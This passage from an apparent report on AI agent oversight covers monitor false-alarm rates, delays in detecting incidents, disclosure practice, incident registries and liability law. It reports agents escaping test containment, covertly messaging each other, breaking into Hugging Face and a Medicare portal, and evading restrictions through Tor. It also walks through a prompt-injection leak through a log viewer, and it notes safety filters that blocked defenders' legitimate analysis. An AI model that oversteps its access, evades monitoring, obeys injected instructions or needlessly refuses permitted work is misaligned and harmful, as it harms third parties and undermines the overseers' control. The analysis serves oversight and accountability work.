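This result requires the two checks to make independent mistakes. Two language models trained on similar examples might both flag a newsletter about prompt injection, for instance, because it quotes the attacks it describes. If the second check kept 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, most of the improvement would disappear:

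| System | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 990 | about 100,000 | 1.0% |
| With a second check that keeps 1% of false alarms | 940 | about 1,000 | 48% |
| With a second check that keeps 20% of false alarms | 940 | about 20,000 | 4.5% |

Most of the real alarms would also concern attacks that failed. If the model resists 99% of attacks, about ten of the 1,000 users targeted each day are compromised. An investigator looking for victims would have to find those ten among the 101,000 alarms.

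Long tasks are more likely to trigger false alarms if the monitor checks each step separately. If a task has 50 steps and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. The service would then wrongly flag about 4.9 million tasks a day.

The same false-alarm rate is much easier to tolerate when the monitor only pauses the task and asks the user. At 0.1% per task, someone who gives her agent ten tasks a day would get a false alarm about once every 100 days, which is rare enough that she might read the warning. The provider can therefore set a lower threshold for pausing an agent and a higher one for alerting its investigators.

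False alarms can also stop people responding to an attack. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) notes that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work. The filters could not distinguish a defender studying malicious code from an attacker writing it.

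### When people ignore a real alarm

Detection is also useful only if someone acts on it. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) reconstructs what OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face break-in. By 26 May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen the agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, monitoring detected agents scanning other machines for open connections, but OpenAI let the evaluation continue. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems between 10 and 13 July.

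Anthropic found a similar problem in training. Its monitors flagged some training environments as flawed, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of these warnings as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic does not say why, but a long run of false warnings could cause the same fatigue as repeated approval prompts. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings.

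### Detecting an incident live or in the logs

Live detection can limit damage, but even a fast response may follow a late alarm. On 28 July 2026, the security team at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that an agent had submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

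But the activity had begun on 25 July, so the agents had up to three days to act before anyone noticed. AISI says it caught them through general security monitoring because it had no system for monitoring the test in real time. The alert came only because the agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. If it had found another way, it might have continued for longer. OpenAI (2026), whose model was responsible for two of the 19 unsanctioned actions, also says the activity was contained roughly an hour after detection, but its account relies on what AISI told it.

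Anthropic found three incidents by reviewing 141,006 past test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It began the review on 23 July and identified the incidents the next day. The earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything.

That review missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident in them, dating from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, using two stages much like those in the rare-event calculation. Anthropic first scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%). Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others that were similarly severe or worse.

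The wider search is much better evidence than the first, but it does not prove that there were only four incidents. Anthropic could check that the method found the known incidents, but those involved only seven runs. Either stage might have missed an incident that looked different. Raftari argues that an audit's coverage limits its credibility.

| Incident | Activity began | Detection | Approximate delay |
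|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's security test | 25 July 2026 | 28 July, through unusual network traffic | 3 days |
| OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face | 10 July 2026 | 19–20 July, when OpenAI linked suspicious internal activity to the break-in | 10 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April 2026 | 24 July, in a search of past runs | 3 months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | August, in transcripts the first search had missed | 7 months |

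In these incidents, leading developers failed to notice serious misconduct in their own tests for days or months. The tests all had reduced safeguards, so the delays are not a measure of how quickly providers would detect the theft of a ChatGPT user's bank statements. A theft from one mailbox would probably be harder to notice, since it might consist of a single web request among millions.

Before these incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Sampling works poorly for rare events, because a provider that reviews 5% of its runs has only a 5% chance of reviewing the one run in which something happened. Three of Anthropic's four incidents each involved a single run.

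Searching the logs still has advantages over live monitoring. A provider can search the whole record, whereas a live monitor has to classify an action within seconds, based only on what the agent has done so far. The provider can also look for techniques that nobody knew about at the time, and use what it learns to improve its live monitors.

### What monitoring costs in privacy

A provider can search old tasks only if it has kept records of them, and those records are private data. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, it could not have found the January incident in August. The transcripts came from its own tests, so keeping them didn't expose any customer. A similar search of a public agent's logs would mean inspecting the private mail and files of millions of people who had done nothing wrong.

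Zero data retention makes such a search impossible but still allows live monitoring. A monitor can inspect a task and block an action before the provider deletes the data. After the deletion, the provider lacks most of the account's history, so it can't tell a customer whether a newly discovered attack reached her. Hostile users can exploit this missing history, as the virologists' platform did.

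The provider could keep only part of the record, such as a list of the tools an agent used and the websites it contacted. This would often be enough to recognise a theft like ZombieAgent, but the list would still be sensitive, because a visit to a clinic's website can reveal an illness. The provider could also store a digital fingerprint of each email, a short code computed from its text, instead of the email itself. If researchers later discovered a malicious email, the provider could compare fingerprints to check whether anyone had received an identical copy. An attacker could avoid a match by changing one character in each copy.

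Encryption doesn't remove the conflict between monitoring and privacy. The provider has to decrypt a prompt to run the model on it, so a monitor can read it then. Encrypting the stored logs protects them from a thief who copies the files, but not from employees who have the key. A provider could run the monitor on hardware that its staff cannot inspect and show them only whether it raised an alarm. But then nobody at the provider could read the task to check whether the alarm was real.

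The rare-event problem affects privacy most directly through human review. With one monitor, reviewers would read the private tasks of about 100,000 innocent people every day. The second check reduces this to about 1,000 if its errors are independent of the first monitor's. A more accurate monitor therefore protects privacy as well as security. Asking the user about an alarm before a reviewer reads the task also protects privacy, since she already has the right to read her own mail.

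Reviewing a flagged task can even complete the theft that a monitor had stopped. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes a flaw in the website where developers read the logs of apps they have built on OpenAI's models. PromptArmor demonstrated it with a mock banking app:

1. The app's AI assistant read a web page containing hidden instructions.
2. It produced an answer with an image whose web address contained the customer's private data.
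3. The app recognised the attack, blocked the answer and flagged the conversation for review.
4. The developer opened the log. OpenAI's log viewer tried to display the image, which sent the data to the attacker's server.

The app's monitor worked, but the log viewer lacked the same protection. The attack could also work without a monitor. If the app only removed the image, the user might see an odd, empty answer and give it a thumbs-down, which would again lead a developer to open the log.

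PromptArmor reported the flaw in November 2025 through Bugcrowd, which closed the report as not applicable. OpenAI reopened it on 22 January 2026, after PromptArmor had published its findings, and said it was working on a fix. PromptArmor demonstrated the flaw itself and reports no real victims. A log viewer can prevent this kind of leak by showing the agent's output as plain text, so that opening the log loads nothing from the internet.

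## Who is told about an incident and how incidents are counted

When a monitor or a log search uncovers an incident, the provider often learns of it before the people affected do. The provider then has to decide whether to tell them, a regulator or the public, and how soon. Much of what outsiders know about agents' failures depends on those decisions.

### The Medicare portal

The best documented example began on 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia). An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the case using almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages, which the government released on 23 November.

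According to OpenAI, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The agent breached both confidentiality and integrity, though apparently without much harm.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the previous step |
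|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing past runs | Up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | At least 29 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 1 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 4 |
| 19 September | The responsible minister's team tells the prime minister's office | 4 |
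| Late September | The prime minister tells the public | At least 4 |

The portal stayed open to the same attack for 88 days, and the agency was responsible for only the last five. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and then at least 29 to report it. The reporting delay is harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the flaw by then and anyone else who found it could still have used it.

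OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said that staff saw the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact technical staff, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Their email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI thus reported the break-in much as an outside researcher would report a bug, although its own agent had already exploited the vulnerability.

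The victim also wanted to limit publicity. On 18 September the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Victims can have a good reason for this, since publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers, but by then the portal had been offline for three days.

Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not reported it. He promised that the company would now notify victims immediately, even if it had only partial information. OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about a later break-in within 48 hours. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. OpenAI cautioned that a notification does not automatically mean a significant security incident (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*),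 so that figure is not a count of serious breaches.

Wang and colleagues built an offline imitation of the Medicare case. Five current models entered the restricted part of the portal in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 control sessions. This suggests that many models will enter a restricted area when a way in is available. The experiment does not reproduce how OpenAI's agent got in, because the models used a sign-in saved in the browser, while that agent needed no account.

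### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing old runs after a more serious incident in July, which happened during a test of how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July incident mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. The agents misused an internal package store to leave each other messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test, and obtained limited private data. The store ran Artifactory, which was later found to connect ChatGPT users' containers as well.

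Hugging Face noticed the attack itself. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this one day later, compared with at least 29 days in the Medicare case. Unlike the Medicare incident, the attack was already public by then. The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had also told American federal agencies, and the FBI declined to comment.

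The team that noticed the agents' unauthorised internet access in late May had also seen message board activity, according to OpenAI. But the leaders who handled a 5 July security incident involving the same store did not know the board existed. One department can therefore discover a problem without the people who could stop it finding out.

These were real incidents for Hugging Face and Services Australia, but adding such cases to a count of harmed users would be a mistake because they were not failures of the public ChatGPT service. No customer had asked for the work, and OpenAI says the events at Hugging Face did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its products. The test also asked the agents to exploit software, which few users do.

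Incidents during tests are still evidence about the public service. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers use, reproduced one of the exploits. The same company also has to notice an incident, decide what it means and tell the victim, whether the agent was working for a customer or taking a test. The loss of users' files and databases described in OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is a better example of a failure in the public service itself.

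### What OpenAI has promised to publish

In early September, outside researchers reported about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged its agents' role. OpenAI officials had known about the episode and chosen not to disclose it, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI's explanation was that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

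On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then investigate it and decide whether to publish. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, with no fixed timetable for complex cases.

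OpenAI told Varghese that the Hugging Face break-in would have been a complex case, according to *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*. So the deadlines do not cover the kind of incident that outsiders most need to know about. One reason to exempt complex cases is that they may involve a third party that needs time to repair its systems. But a deadline for telling that third party privately would not interfere with repairs, and the Medicare case suggests it would be worth having.

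OpenAI released six reports with the framework, the earliest about an event in October 2025. It described them as a first set and warned against using them to infer how often models misbehave. The framework's definition also excludes faults not caused by model misbehavior, such as the 2023 ChatGPT cache error that exposed strangers' conversations.

The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot also reported incidents months after they happened. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other companies and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

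### Bug bounties and missing numbers

Researchers who find a flaw can report it through a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays for private reports. Researchers reported both ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent to OpenAI through Bugcrowd. Private reporting gives the company time to fix a flaw before criminals learn about it. However, a bounty report describes a flaw, so the company can pay for the report and fix the flaw without checking whether anyone has already used it against customers.

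People who report a flaw also depend on the company to agree that it is one. Bugcrowd rejected PromptArmor's report on OpenAI's log viewer, and OpenAI reopened it only after PromptArmor had published. OpenAI similarly keeps discretion over when to publish flaws it finds in other people's software. Its policy does not commit it to strict timelines, but allows publication if attackers are exploiting the flaw or the software's maker is unlikely to act.

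Many flaws in ordinary software receive a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Administrators use the number to check whether their version of a program has the flaw and whether they have installed the fix. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers, so its customers have nothing to install, and the provider of such a service may see little reason to request a number.

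Prompt injection also doesn't fit well in the CVE catalogue. A CVE entry normally describes a weakness in particular versions of a product, which a later version removes, but retraining a model does not remove prompt injection. It is easier to assign a CVE number to the specific route through which data escaped.

Some agent flaws do have CVE numbers. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists four, including EchoLeak and Reprompt, all in Microsoft products. This probably reflects policy more than security, because Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would assign CVE numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to act. A count of CVE entries would therefore make Microsoft look worse than a competitor that fixes the same flaws without disclosing them. The competitor's customers may also never learn that they should check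 for past data theft.

### What the registries count

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of agent failures from 2022 to 2026. After merging duplicates, it contains 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation. A generative AI system acted in 336 of these, and 81 of the 336 (24%) involved realised harm, meaning a real person or organisation suffered the consequences. EchoLeak does not count as realised harm because nobody has documented a customer who lost data.

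It would be easy to conclude that agents cause harm 24% of the time. The breakdown shows why that is wrong:

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt outside a test | 56 | 44 |
| Failure without an attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Flaw reported to the company responsible | 164 | 2 |
| Researcher's demonstration | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 336 | 81 |

The 24% depends mostly on how many researchers' findings the registry contains. If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the share would fall to 19% without anyone being safer. Leaving out one prolific source, Embrace The Red, raises it to 31%.

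Calculating a rate of harm requires knowing how many tasks agents carried out and how many caused harm. The registry has neither number, because it leaves out harm that nobody noticed or published and the many tasks in which nothing went wrong. One record can also represent either a single victim or a campaign with thousands.

Comparisons within the registry have the same problem. Realised harm appears in 8% of the records on assistants and 54% of those on fully autonomous agents. But 76 of the 83 assistant records are reported flaws or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 on autonomous agents. Autonomous agents may well be more dangerous, but these figures are not enough to show that they are.

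The registry is more useful for identifying what security tests omit. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a well-known test in which all 1,054 cases involve an attacker. The full registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. Wang and colleagues also found that most real harm involved no attacker.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge a conflict of interest, since they work for a company that sells security for agents. They also acknowledge that a quotation proves only that a source made a claim. The claims are often inaccurate. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of the 253 incident records they collected, usually to fix a number, a date or a model name. Sources contradicted another two. In one, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and found human error.

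The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a broader monitor based on news reports. It separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. An AI system writes the explanations for these labels, sometimes inconsistently. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* classifies the breach at Hugging Face as part of a "hazard" with no realised harm. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classifies the same breach as an incident because it compromised the company's systems. The second classification is plainly right, and the choice between the two changes the monitor's incident count.

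Improving the counts would require better incident reports. Pustozerova and colleagues asked 23 experts what a report on a compromised agent should contain. They recommend recording the sequence of steps that led to the incident, including the tools the agent used, its permissions, and what it read from and wrote to memory. In an attack like ZombieAgent, a report that covered only the final conversation would omit the file used to plant the false memory weeks earlier.

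A report this detailed could contain the victim's email or reveal a working attack, and criminals might target the database that stores it. A sensible arrangement would be to give investigators the full record and publish a summary.

### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to a general duty to report leaks. A company that controls personal data must notify the regulator of a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The rule covers accidents as well as attacks. It lets a company send the facts in stages, so an unfinished investigation does not excuse a company from reporting. If contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort, the company can make a public announcement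 instead. An announcement would suit a case like the 53 leaked images, whose owners OpenAI said it could not identify.

The GDPR applies only to personal data, so an agent that steals a company's source code or books an unwanted flight may not trigger its reporting requirement. The 72-hour reporting deadline starts only when the company becomes aware of the breach, so a provider that rarely searches its logs will have fewer breaches to report.

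Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets a separate duty to report serious incidents. It covers high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, so it does not apply to most general-purpose assistants. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that the article has applied since 2 August 2026, but that the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that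 a wiki full of agents' messages does not fit neatly into these categories.

The AI Act also requires companies to keep logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short to investigate an attack that builds up slowly. Anthropic found one of its incidents about seven months after it happened, which supports their concern.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or notify an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The law reserves the term for extreme events:

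- deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control over a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases such a risk

The Hugging Face break-in might qualify under the last of these, but the theft of messages from a few thousand mailboxes would not. California's older data-breach law could cover such a theft, depending on what the messages contained. The state keeps SB 53 reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, so officials will learn much more about reported incidents than users will.

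When the Medicare breach occurred, Australia had no rule specifically requiring AI incidents to be reported. Its government is considering one. OpenAI told the October inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

American authorities can also use laws that predate AI agents. In September 2026 an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. State governments sued OpenAI in November. An investigation or a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records that no researcher could obtain, but neither establishes that the company broke the law.

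### Who should answer for an agent's act

Meta's terms make users responsible for what Muse does, while Schneier argues that the company should be responsible. The case for holding the user responsible is that she chooses the task, grants the access and gets the benefit. If she asks for a flight, she also knows best which one she wants. If the provider had to pay for every bad purchase, she would have less reason to check what she was approving, and the provider might refuse useful tasks or charge everyone more.

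The case for making the provider bear the loss is that it can prevent failures that no user can. Suppose a hidden email hijacks the agents of 10,000 people and costs each of them $200, for a total of $2 million. If a $500,000 repair would have prevented this, the provider should have made the repair, but it has little financial reason to if its users bear the loss. No single user could retrain the model, or even find out that the same email had reached 9,999 others.

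Responsibility should therefore depend on who could have prevented the harm. A user who clearly approves a non-refundable booking should pay for it. The provider should pay if its agent made the booking without asking, or if an attacker hijacked the agent through an email that the user never saw. The attacker is also to blame, but victims will seldom find him. Approvals are harder to judge because many approval prompts do not explain what the user is agreeing to.

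Terms of service between a company and its users don't determine what either owes to outsiders. The woman whose Signal message Muse read never accepted Meta's terms, and Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, which had no user to share the blame. Businesses that offer agents to the public may also be held responsible for what those agents do. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misled about fares, although the airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

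In the EU, a new product liability directive will cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers will be liable for damage from a defective product even if they were not negligent. The damage can include the destruction of private data, so a user whose agent deleted her family photographs could have a claim. The directive does not cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy by themselves, so a claim over an unwanted Airbnb booking or a leaked bank statement would have to rely on another law, such as the GDPR.

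Whatever the rule, the user will struggle to prove her case, because the provider holds the record of what the agent read and did. The directive partly addresses this by allowing a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective.
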